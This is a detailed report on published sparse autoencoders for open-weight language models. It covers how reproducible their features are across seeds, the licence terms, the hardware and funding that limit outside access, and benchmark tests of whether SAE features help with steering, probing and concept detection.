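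Goodfire's release fails a strict version of the test. The conversations are public, and Goodfire says it started from training settings that Anthropic published in April 2024. In its earlier work on Llama 3, Goodfire used those settings but tuned the weight of the sparsity penalty and didn't publish the final value. An outsider could adjust the penalty until L0 reached 91, which would give an autoencoder of the same general kind. It would lack Goodfire's filter, because the company has not published a list of what it removed. Comparing reconstruction errors wouldn't show whether the attempt had worked, because the filtered file should have a higher error than the autoencoder Goodfire originally trained.

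All three do better here than Qwen-Scope, whose training text is private.

### Same data, different seeds

An outsider who has the right text, code and settings may still get a dictionary with different features, because training starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much the features differ.

They trained two TopK autoencoders that differed only in their random seed on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens of Pythia's training text in the same order.

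An autoencoder's features have no natural order, so feature 7 in one dictionary may correspond to feature 20,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose paired features across the dictionaries by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. In the toy case with four numbers, feature 5, (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), has a similarity of 0.8 with feature 2, (0, 1, 0, 0), and 0.6 with feature 1, (1, 0, 0, 0).

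A method called the Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Take two dictionaries with two features each:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

A1 and B1 are the closest pair, but matching them would leave A2 with B2, for a total of 1.00. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65.

Paulo and Belrose paired the features twice, once by their encoder directions and once by their decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7.

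By this definition, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features trained on the output of an MLP, the figure was 30%. Most pairs had either high or low similarity, so the result doesn't depend much on a few borderline cases.

The table shows three pairs from the Pythia dictionaries, with the detection score of each label.

| Similarity | Feature from the first seed | Its partner from the second seed |
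|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (94%) | Adverbs of frequency (99%) |
| 0.75 | Percent signs (95%) | Percent signs (97%) |
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations (87%) | Characters inside longer words, often not in English (56%) |

Paulo and Belrose picked the last pair to show that a feature can have a clear meaning and still be absent from the other dictionary. Such cases are not typical. Features that appeared in many dictionaries generally had better labels, but a significant fraction of those found in only one also scored well.

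The share of features unique to one run fell only slowly as runs were added. With nine seeds, about 35% of an average dictionary's features still appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries. The trend suggested that some features would remain unique however many runs were added.

Wider dictionaries and higher values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. On GPT-2, autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty shared more features than TopK ones, even at a similar L0. Earlier studies of the older type had found more than 90% of features in common, though with smaller dictionaries. OpenAI's switch to TopK, which most later publishers followed, may therefore have made features harder to reproduce.

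That last point is disputed. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that TopK should be more consistent, because fixing the number of active features can, under certain conditions, leave only one possible dictionary. They tested this on artificial data built from 16 known features, with three active at a time. TopK recovered the features almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.97, against 0.63 for the older type. But the team had given the autoencoder exactly the right width and k, and nobody knows the right values for a language model or whether any exist.

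Song and colleagues also report an average similarity of 0.80 between TopK dictionaries trained on a real language model. This can't be compared directly with the 42%, which is the share of features that pass Paulo and Belrose's similarity threshold of 0.7. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the features would pass.

No one has shown that any of the three Llama 3.1 releases passes this test, and none includes a second dictionary trained the same way from another seed. The 30% for Llama 3 8B is probably the best guide, since that model has the same architecture as Llama 3.1 8B and had similar training. The overlap should be lower for EleutherAI's dictionaries, which are twice as wide as the ones in that test, and higher for Goodfire's, which is narrower and probably uses the older penalty.

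Publishing the seed would help an outsider rebuild the same dictionary, but it wouldn't show that the features are more than a product of that seed. Using one seed for several autoencoders can also make comparisons between them misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which they think probably explains why other researchers found it easy to match features between neighbouring layers.

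### One dictionary among many

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives "a pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activations rather than a full list of the features the model uses. So a published dictionary is one of many the same procedure could have produced.

Variation between training seeds matters most for negative results. If a safety researcher searches Llama Scope for a feature about deceiving the user and finds none, another seed might have produced one. Variation also raises labeling costs, because labels written for one dictionary don't carry over to the next unless the features match. Song and colleagues point out that consistency matters more when the training text is private. Outsiders can't check such a dictionary against the data, so seeing a feature reappear in several runs would be some of the best evidence they could get. Neither Qwen nor OpenAI supplied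 that evidence with its release.

One reply is that the features that change from run to run are mostly unimportant. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted how often each feature came back. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. On average, a feature came back about 75% of the time. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the model, layer and width differ, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

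The team then deleted features and measured the damage. Stable features are active more than twice as often as unstable ones, so to make the comparison fair, the team deleted four unstable features for every stable one. Deleting the stable ones still harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more. The unstable features tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable features.

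The unstable features weren't random either. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions changed between runs but stayed within much the same region of the activation space. For example, one run might learn these three features:

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

Another might learn these:

(⅔, ⅔, ⅓), (−⅔, ⅓, ⅔), (⅓, −⅔, ⅔)

No feature in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space, which the two runs divided into different features.

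This result is more useful for learning roughly what a model represents than for assigning a meaning to an individual feature. The evidence comes mainly from GPT-2, which is far smaller than Llama. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in Llama, though its dictionary was also wider.

Another reply is that people who use the same file don't need the features to be reproducible. If two groups study feature 12,345 in Goodfire's autoencoder, they are studying the same direction in the same model, and either can check the other's experiment. They would lose this shared reference if each group retrained the autoencoder. Users can also test features for a particular purpose, as the sycophancy study does by keeping only those whose activity rises steadily over seven levels of increasingly sycophantic text. A feature that passes is useful for detecting sycophancy whether or not training with another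 seed would have produced it.

Good performance does not prove that an autoencoder has learned the right features. Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, reconstruction was already very close to that of the full version, but only 29% of the features matched. With 5 million, reconstruction was slightly worse and 2% matched. An outsider could therefore retrain an autoencoder on much less data and get nearly the same score on the usual tests, yet recover almost none of the original features.

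More data won't necessarily make two dictionaries learn the same features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that they will converge if, among other conditions, there is a single best dictionary and training finds it. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that at least one of those conditions fails in practice.

Publishers could do more to make features consistent between seeds. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a change to the training method that improves consistency for both TopK and the older type. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and trained briefly from that starting point. The resulting dictionary reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. An easier step would be to train a few extra copies and publish, next to each feature, the share of copies in which it reappeared. For a single-layer release like Goodfire's,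 this would take little work compared with labelling the features.

### What Meta's licence passes on

Anyone who uses one of these three autoencoders also needs Meta's permission to use Llama, whatever licence the autoencoder has, because a publisher can only license what it owns.

Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, the download page for the base model, includes the full agreement. Users have to accept it and share their contact details before they can download the weights. They may then use, change and redistribute the model without paying, but Meta attaches conditions:

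- They must follow Meta's use policy, which bans military uses and the operation of critical infrastructure, among other things.
- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out needs a separate licence, which Meta can refuse.
- Anyone who redistributes the model or a derivative work must include the agreement and display "Built with Llama".
- Anyone who uses the model or its "outputs or results" to train another AI model and then distributes it must begin that model's name with "Llama".
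- Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks the terms, who must then delete the model.

The agreement doesn't mention autoencoders, and it isn't obvious how these rules apply to them. An autoencoder contains none of Llama's weights, but its publisher trained it on Llama's activations. If activations count as "results" and an autoencoder counts as an AI model, the naming rule applies. The names of Goodfire's and OpenMOSS's releases begin with "Llama", but EleutherAI's "sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x" doesn't, so it would break the rule.

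It is also unclear whether an autoencoder is a derivative work. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows that Meta narrowed a related clause. The Llama 3 terms covered any product that "uses" the model, while the Llama 3.1 terms cover any product that "contains" it. The change probably helps people who publish only an autoencoder file. A hosted service such as Ember, which ran Llama itself, would have been covered under both versions.

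Under the agreement, people own the derivative works they make. OpenMOSS can therefore offer the autoencoders on its *Llama-Scope* page under Apache 2.0, although Meta's conditions on redistribution might still apply to them. Goodfire was more cautious and put its own file under Meta's licence.

An autoencoder's licence matters less in practice than it seems to, because most uses also require running the underlying model. A company above the 700-million-user limit can download Llama Scope freely, but it can't run Llama with it without asking Meta. A small company that breaks Meta's use policy could keep the Apache-licensed autoencoder but lose the right to run Llama and have to delete it. The more permissive licence mainly helps people who study the autoencoder without the model, for example by comparing its directions with those from another seed. Pythia is itself under Apache 2.0, so a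 publisher can release an autoencoder for it that others can use without any of these conditions.

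## Which models can outsiders study, and for how long?

Three publishers have released autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, which fits on one graphics card. Most interpretability research has used models of that size or smaller, which are much less capable than the best available. Outsiders can now experiment on some much larger models, but only while somebody pays for the computers.

### The survey of 184 papers

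Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tried to measure the gap in 2024, while building NDIF. They started with the 411 works cited in a recent overview of interpretability by Ferrando and others. They excluded works published before 2019, works without experiments on a model, and studies that used only closed, custom-built or non-transformer models. That left 184 papers on the internals of open-weight transformers.

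For each paper, the team looked up the MMLU score of the largest model studied. MMLU is a test of general knowledge with four options per question, so random guessing gets about 25% right. The scores came from two public leaderboards, and the team averaged them when a model appeared on both. A few older models had no score, so the team estimated one from models of similar size.

Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40%. More capable open models were already available, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and hardware were part of the reason. They also found that the median model developers released for download was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times as large by 2024.

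These figures are out of date, and they had weaknesses from the start. The overview by Ferrando and others appeared in May 2024, so the count stops around then, two months before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. February 2023 is also an early starting date. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* names Llama 2 70B, from mid-2023, as the first open model that approached the leading closed ones. Many papers from that year must also have used models chosen months before publication. An overview of methods probably favours papers that introduced new methods, and those papers often used small models. The team also had a reason to look for a gap, since it was building a service to close it.

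*NDIF*, the 2026 conference poster, still describes the 184 studies as recent and reports a 40% gap on MMLU between the models researchers usually analyse and the leading systems.

### Newer counts

Nobody seems to have repeated the MMLU comparison for later papers, but *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) covers part of the question. It reviews research up to July 2025 on what language models know about syntax. BERT, a Google model from 2018, accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and mBERT together account for 62%. These figures reflect past research better than current research, because they include many papers from years when BERT was a sensible choice and, according to the review, researchers are moving to a wider range of models.

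*Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of research findings about AI models, includes an analysis of papers from ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Most of the findings were based on correlations. A minority were based on what the catalogue classes as observational or interventional evidence, and most of those came from open models. The analysis doesn't measure how capable the models were.

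A study from August 2026 shows how hardware still determines which models outsiders can study. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) used the newest release from each of several well-known open-weight model families, in the largest version that would run on one A100 chip. That meant Gemma 3 at 27 billion parameters and Qwen3 at 14 billion, but Llama 3.1 at only 8 billion, because the next size up has 70 billion. Several of these models are far better than anything of their size in 2023, so a researcher with one chip can study better models than at the time of the NDIF survey, though the largest models remain as inaccessible as before.

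### Why size is a barrier

A model's weights have to be in memory before anyone can run an experiment on it. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, so at two bytes each, its weights take up 810 gigabytes. The A100 and H100 chips in most research clusters hold at most 80 gigabytes each, so the weights alone need eleven chips. Servers usually hold eight, so the model has to run across two machines.

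| Model | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Memory for weights | 80-gigabyte chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 2 | 16 GB | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 54 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 2 | 140 GB | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 1 | 671 GB | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 2 | 810 GB | 11 |
| A model with a trillion parameters | 1,000 billion | 2 | 2,000 GB | 25 |

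These are minimums, because a model also stores some information about each earlier token while it processes a text. Raschka's *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures* lists this as 256 kibibytes per token for Qwen3 32B, which can handle 128,000 tokens at once. A text of that length adds about 34 gigabytes to the 64 gigabytes of weights, so the model fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip for short prompts but not for the longest ones.

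Mixture-of-experts models reduce computation but not memory use. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. It scores 6.6 on the general ability index that Raschka quotes, close to the 7.3 of Qwen3 32B, which uses all of its parameters for every token. Because different tokens require different parameters, all 60 gigabytes of Qwen3-30B-A3B still have to be loaded.

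Researchers can also compress a model by rounding its parameters. At half a byte per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 203 gigabytes and fits on three chips. But rounding slightly changes the activations that interpretability researchers want to study. An autoencoder trained on the original model may fit the compressed one less well, and researchers would eventually have to check their results on the full version.

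### Looking, downloading and intervening

Outsiders can sometimes view a model's features but do little else with them. Suppose a publisher labels a feature "deception", and a researcher suspects it actually responds to fiction. With a viewer like OpenAI's for GPT-4, she can read the passages the publisher chose to show. If they all come from novels, her suspicion grows, but she can't test whether the feature also responds to a news report about fraud.

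An outside researcher who can download the autoencoder and the model can run the news report through both. She can also strengthen the feature and see whether the model starts lying or telling stories. Nobody can stop her or see what she is doing, but she needs enough memory to hold the model. With a hosted service she doesn't need that memory, but she has to follow the host's rules.

Neuronpedia and NDIF have very different rules for users. Neuronpedia allows up to four prompts of 256 tokens per request to the 70-billion-parameter Llama, according to its November 2025 update, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. Getting a feature's activations on a million tokens would take almost 1,000 requests. NDIF's users write their own code and can change any layer. Neuronpedia is therefore the easier place to test a feature somebody has already found, while NDIF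 suits a researcher trying out a new method.

Even a very small model may be available only for viewing. Visitors to Neuronpedia can browse a GPT-2 small autoencoder that OpenAI made in December 2023, but to search it by running new text through the model, they have to ask the team to turn that feature on. GPT-2 small takes up about a quarter of a gigabyte, so memory can't be the main reason for the restriction, but somebody still has to set up each model and keep it running.

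### The most capable model in each channel

The table lists the most capable models that each channel has opened to outsiders, with Gemma Scope 2 included for comparison.

| Publisher | Model | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Read passages that activate a feature |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Download the models and autoencoders |
| Goodfire | DeepSeek R1 | Download the model and autoencoders, search example passages |
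| Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B | Download the model and autoencoder, or use both through Neuronpedia |
| NDIF | DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 405B | Run their own experiments remotely |
| EleutherAI | Llama 3.1 8B | Download the model and autoencoders |
| EleutherAI | Pythia 12B | Download the model, checkpoints and training text |
| Google DeepMind with Neuronpedia | Gemma 3 27B | Download the model and autoencoders, or steer it online |

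Qwen3.5-27B has a twenty-fifth as many parameters as R1, but it is newer and may well do better on many tasks. It is also much easier to study. Its weights take up 54 gigabytes and the autoencoder for one layer takes up less than 2, so a single 80-gigabyte chip can hold both.

Researchers can also combine channels when one lacks something they need. Goodfire published features for R1 but offers no way to run the model. NDIF does run it, without supplying features, so a researcher could take a direction from Goodfire's file and add it to the activations of NDIF's copy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is also covered by more than one channel. Andy Arditi, an outside researcher, trained autoencoders for it, which Neuronpedia hosts, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists the model among those that users can load on demand. Outsiders can therefore do far more with this OpenAI model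 than with GPT-4.

Of these channels, only Goodfire's work inside OpenAI gives outsiders access to the internals of the best closed models. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*).

The distance to the best open-weight models is easier to reduce. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks that was online by May 2026, compares when closed and open models first reached the same scores. Open models were about 8 to 10 months behind on benchmarks with private questions and 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks, which developers can more easily train for. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

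By December 2026, R1 was 23 months old. Closed models had already reached its level when it came out, so anyone studying R1 on NDIF is at least 23 months behind the leading closed models. If the gap between open and closed models is still around 8 to 10 months, more than half of that delay comes from using an old open model rather than from the secrecy of closed ones.

NDIF could shorten the delay by loading newer models, which users can already request. Its largest machine has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, enough for roughly 560 billion parameters at two bytes each or twice as many at one byte. A model that size would leave no room for experiments, and a bigger one would need a bigger machine. Features are likely to arrive even later than the models, because someone has to train a new autoencoder for each one.

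### What remains when a publisher stops

A scientific finding about a model should still hold when someone runs the model again. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) starts from that expectation and considers how the restrictions on closed models limit what researchers can conclude from them. For interpretability artifacts, which models outsiders can study, and for how long, depends mostly on whether they have copies of the models.

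Downloadable files are the safest form of release because anyone can copy them. Goodfire, Qwen and EleutherAI all put their autoencoders on Hugging Face. All 14 Qwen-Scope groups take up about 500 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Complete training records are harder to save. Pythia 12B has 154 checkpoints of about 24 gigabytes each, or 3.7 terabytes in total, so few people will have a full copy if Hugging Face ever stops hosting them for free. Files in a publisher's own storage are more likely to be lost, since the publisher can delete them before anyone else notices that they matter.

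Code becomes outdated faster than data. NDIF moved its hosted models to NNsight 0.4 in early 2025 and released a test version of the redesigned 0.5 that June. A researcher repeating an old experiment on her own machine can install the old version, but on a shared service she has to use whatever version the server supports and may have to rewrite the experiment first. EleutherAI's outdated loading instructions cause a similar but smaller problem, because a user can fix them in a minute.

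A hosted service can disappear, as Ember did in early 2026. How much that matters depends on what else the publisher has released. If NDIF closed, researchers could still get NNsight, the server code and every model it runs, but they would need their own hardware. If OpenAI took down its GPT-4 viewer, outsiders would have nothing to rebuild it from.

### How Neuronpedia took over Goodfire's features

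When Goodfire retired Ember, Neuronpedia already offered part of what Ember did. About three months earlier, in November 2025, it had added the autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model the site had supported. Neuronpedia said it was responding to popular demand, "just in time for your ICLR rebuttals", when researchers answer criticism of papers submitted to the conference.

At first, Neuronpedia users could browse the features, read automatically written labels and measure activations on their own text. Neuronpedia added steering on 22 November. Together, these tools replaced most of what Ember's users would soon lose. The new labels may differ from Goodfire's, so anyone comparing results with an older study should check the feature itself rather than rely on its label. Neuronpedia also can't restore the features that Goodfire filtered out.

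The November update listed search by new text as available through Neuronpedia's programming interface, but a January 2026 copy of the website's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* page still had it switched off. A visitor who looked only at the website could easily have concluded that the features were just for viewing.

This rescue worked because Goodfire had published the autoencoder, Meta had published the model, and Neuronpedia could get enough memory to run it. Nobody had planned it as a replacement for Ember, and there was no guarantee that it would cover everything. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B chat model, Neuronpedia's November update added Arditi's autoencoders at seven layers. These include layer 19, which Goodfire's file also covers, but the two dictionaries are different, so a study that relied on a particular Goodfire feature can't simply switch to Arditi's.

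### Who pays for Neuronpedia

Most of Neuronpedia's money comes from donors concerned with AI safety. *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, an old Manifund funding request for the site, names Manifund, a charity platform, as the site's first donor. In March 2025, Lin thanked three grantmakers for especially important contributions: the Long Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and AISTOF, a fund for AI safety projects. He also thanked OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose data and code he had used for the first version, but did not say whether it had given money. Anthropic also funds the site.

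Lin gives no amounts or end dates for this support. The public can donate through Ashgro, but the only donor named on Decode's fundraising page is David Chanin, who also helped write Neuronpedia's January 2026 update, so small donations probably don't pay for the computers. Some of the other support comes from companies whose models and methods appear on the site. This gives the companies a reason to keep the site open, but it also makes the site partly dependent on them.

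The site was active in late 2026. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists six posts between May and November, and the latest announces pages for 8.6 million neurons in nine models. If the money ran out, a successor could start from the public code and data. In March 2025, the data already covered 11 models, with more than 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations. The parts of the site run separately, so the successor could keep the feature pages online without paying for machines to run the models. Keeping the 70-billion-parameter Llama available would take at least two 80-gigabyte chips. Lin thought the biggest risk was that the code was not documented well enough for others to use.

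### NDIF's grant ends in April 2028

NDIF has a much clearer budget. NSF announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for the project. HigherGov's public record of the award, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, lists it as running from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028. By August 2025, NSF had committed $6,191,643, up from $1,609,400 at the start. NSF probably intended to release the rest of the $9 million in later years, having already increased its commitment at least once.

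The grant pays for running models, for developing NNsight, and for a training programme with a network of 63 universities and colleges. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list other supporters of the research, including Open Philanthropy and Manifund, but several of these funded individual team members rather than the service.

HigherGov's record, last updated in August 2025, shows no extension past April 2028. NSF has since made a longer commitment to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), the wider programme whose computers NDIF uses. GovExec (2026) reported in September that NAIRR began as a pilot due to expire in January 2026, and that NSF is now making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure, with a new operations centre.

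This makes it more likely that NDIF will have chips after 2028, but it doesn't pay the people who maintain the software, add models and help users. Without those staff, researchers would get machine time from a permanent computing programme but would have to load the models themselves, the arrangement NDIF was meant to replace. A doctoral student who begins a project on Llama 3.1 405B in December 2026 can count on about 17 months of funded service, less than half the length of most doctorates.

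## Are published autoencoders worth building on?

A downloaded dictionary of features will still work after NDIF's grant runs out, but that matters only if the features are useful. Every channel except shared infrastructure publishes sparse autoencoders. The best argument for publishing them is that one group does the work and others reuse it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, needed about 12 hours on an A100 chip to train each of their single-layer autoencoders, and labelling the features takes additional work. Groups that reuse the same published autoencoder avoid this work and can compare their results.

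The argument assumes that the features correspond to something the model uses and that they help with real tasks. If a simpler method does the same job for a few cents, a shared dictionary saves little. Since January 2025, several teams have tested these assumptions, mostly on dictionaries that others had published.

### Steering and detecting known concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders from Google's original Gemma Scope with a range of other methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It tested two layers of each model, with 500 concepts per layer taken from Neuronpedia's labels for the autoencoders' features.

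For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers that expressed it, and the team added 72 ordinary answers from Gemma. At less than $0.00006 per example, the training data for a concept cost under a cent. The simplest method that used these examples is called difference in means:

direction = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

If the two averages are (5, 4) and (2, 4), the direction is (3, 0). Adding it to an activation steers the model, and measuring how far an activation points that way detects the concept.

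The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Some test passages were deliberately hard, using a related word in a different sense. To test steering, the team pushed the model towards the concept while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

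| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

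Much of the poor detection score comes from the labels. Ignoring them and using the training examples to choose a feature raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. That is still no better than counting words, which doesn't require looking inside the model. Choosing features this way did not improve steering, where autoencoders worked better than linear probes but worse than difference in means.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. They also left Gemma 2 27B out of their tests because the autoencoders Google had released for it came with no public list of concepts.

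### Choosing better features

A feature can respond to a concept without making the model write about it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that AxBench steered with too many features of this kind. One Gemma feature activates on the word "primary". When they strengthened it a lot, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". Another feature promotes the word "hair", and strengthening it made the model write about a girl with "her hair a mess".

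To find features like the second one, they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and strengthen one feature. They then look at the 20 tokens that the feature's direction should promote and take the one the model now ranks highest:

output score ≈ (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The "hair" feature has an output score of 0.81, and the "primary" feature has a score of 0.000005. Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B without features that had low output scores.

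| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The researchers describe the gain as two- to threefold, but part of it appeared before they filtered out any features. They suggest this part may have come from drawing different instructions or from instability in the judge's ratings. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the strictest filter improved steering by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Filtering doesn't help anyone steer towards concepts whose features failed. It also makes the test easier, because the filtered averages leave out all of those concepts while the other methods' averages include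 them.

High output scores were most common in the last third of the model, although Goodfire had found that steering works best near the middle. The output score may favour late layers because it measures only the effect on the next token.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". If a feature's activity predicted which posts had a tag, the tag became its label. They kept the 50 best matches that also passed a minimum output score. On several sites, the features they chose steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. The comparison is loose, because their topics were simpler than AxBench's and prompting also scored higher on them. Dropping the output score made little difference,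 so much of the performance may come from good labels.

Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that steering is hard to do better than prompting, since developers train chat models to follow prompts. They call steering "controlled damage" to a model and don't recommend it for products. They see more value in using it to check labels. If strengthening a "baseball" feature makes the model write about baseball, the label is probably right.

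Researchers have not settled how best to choose features. In August 2026, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* reported that taking the features with the highest statistical scores does not give the best steering. Choosing features also requires some of the work that a shared dictionary was supposed to save. Anyone with enough tagged posts to relabel the features could compute a difference in means from the same posts. The output score needs no labelled data and only one run of the model per feature, so a publisher could calculate it for a whole dictionary and include it in the release.

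### Probes for 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested autoencoders on a different job, training probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page or a sentence is grammatical. They used Gemma Scope's autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests with Llama Scope's for Llama 3.1 8B.

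An ordinary probe reads the model's activation on the last token. The team's SAE probes read the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The team hoped these ready-made concepts would help a probe learn from scarce or messy data.

The comparison imitates a practitioner who has five ordinary methods, picks the one that does best on validation data for each task, and then measures it on new data. The team ran this procedure with and without SAE probes among the choices. With SAE probes included, the practitioner would have picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result would have been slightly worse.

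SAE probes didn't help on average when there were few training examples or when one answer was rare. They also did no better than ordinary probes when some training labels were flipped at random, and they often did worse on unfamiliar data. One feature's score for detecting the phrase "living room" fell from 0.99 in English to 0.64 on text translated into French.

SAE probes had looked better in some early results. When they used the whole text instead of the last token, they beat the ordinary probes on 19.6% of the 60 tasks in that comparison. The team then built an ordinary probe that also used the whole text, and the figure fell to 8.7%. The team writes in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the project, that "we were initially tricked by promising results for SAEs".

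The published labels caused trouble here too. One feature picked out Italian places with a score of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone searching the labels for Italy would have missed it.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, had helped make Gemma Scope. With others at Google DeepMind, they also tested autoencoders on detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that ordinary linear probes did better, and they give this as a reason the team decided to put less work into autoencoders.

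### Partly random features

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests can distinguish a good autoencoder from an arbitrary one. They used two open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, but trained their own autoencoders instead of using published ones.

They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features, and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then gave four types of autoencoder the correct width and L0. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only three, yet it still explained about two-thirds of the variation in the data.

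In a more realistic version, some features were much rarer than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. This is somewhat more encouraging for the autoencoders from OpenAI, Qwen, EleutherAI and OpenMOSS, which used TopK or a variant, than for Google's, which didn't. Even with TopK, someone looking for a rare concept may not find it.

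On the real models, the team compared normal autoencoders with versions that kept some parts at or near random values. The best of these versions usually let each feature's direction move during training, as long as its similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or higher.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
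| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A feature can be partly random and still have learned a lot. For example, a feature that starts at (1, 0) can end at (0.8, 0.6), which has a similarity of 0.6 with (0, 1). In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions have a similarity close to zero, so reaching 0.6 with a useful direction is a large move towards it.

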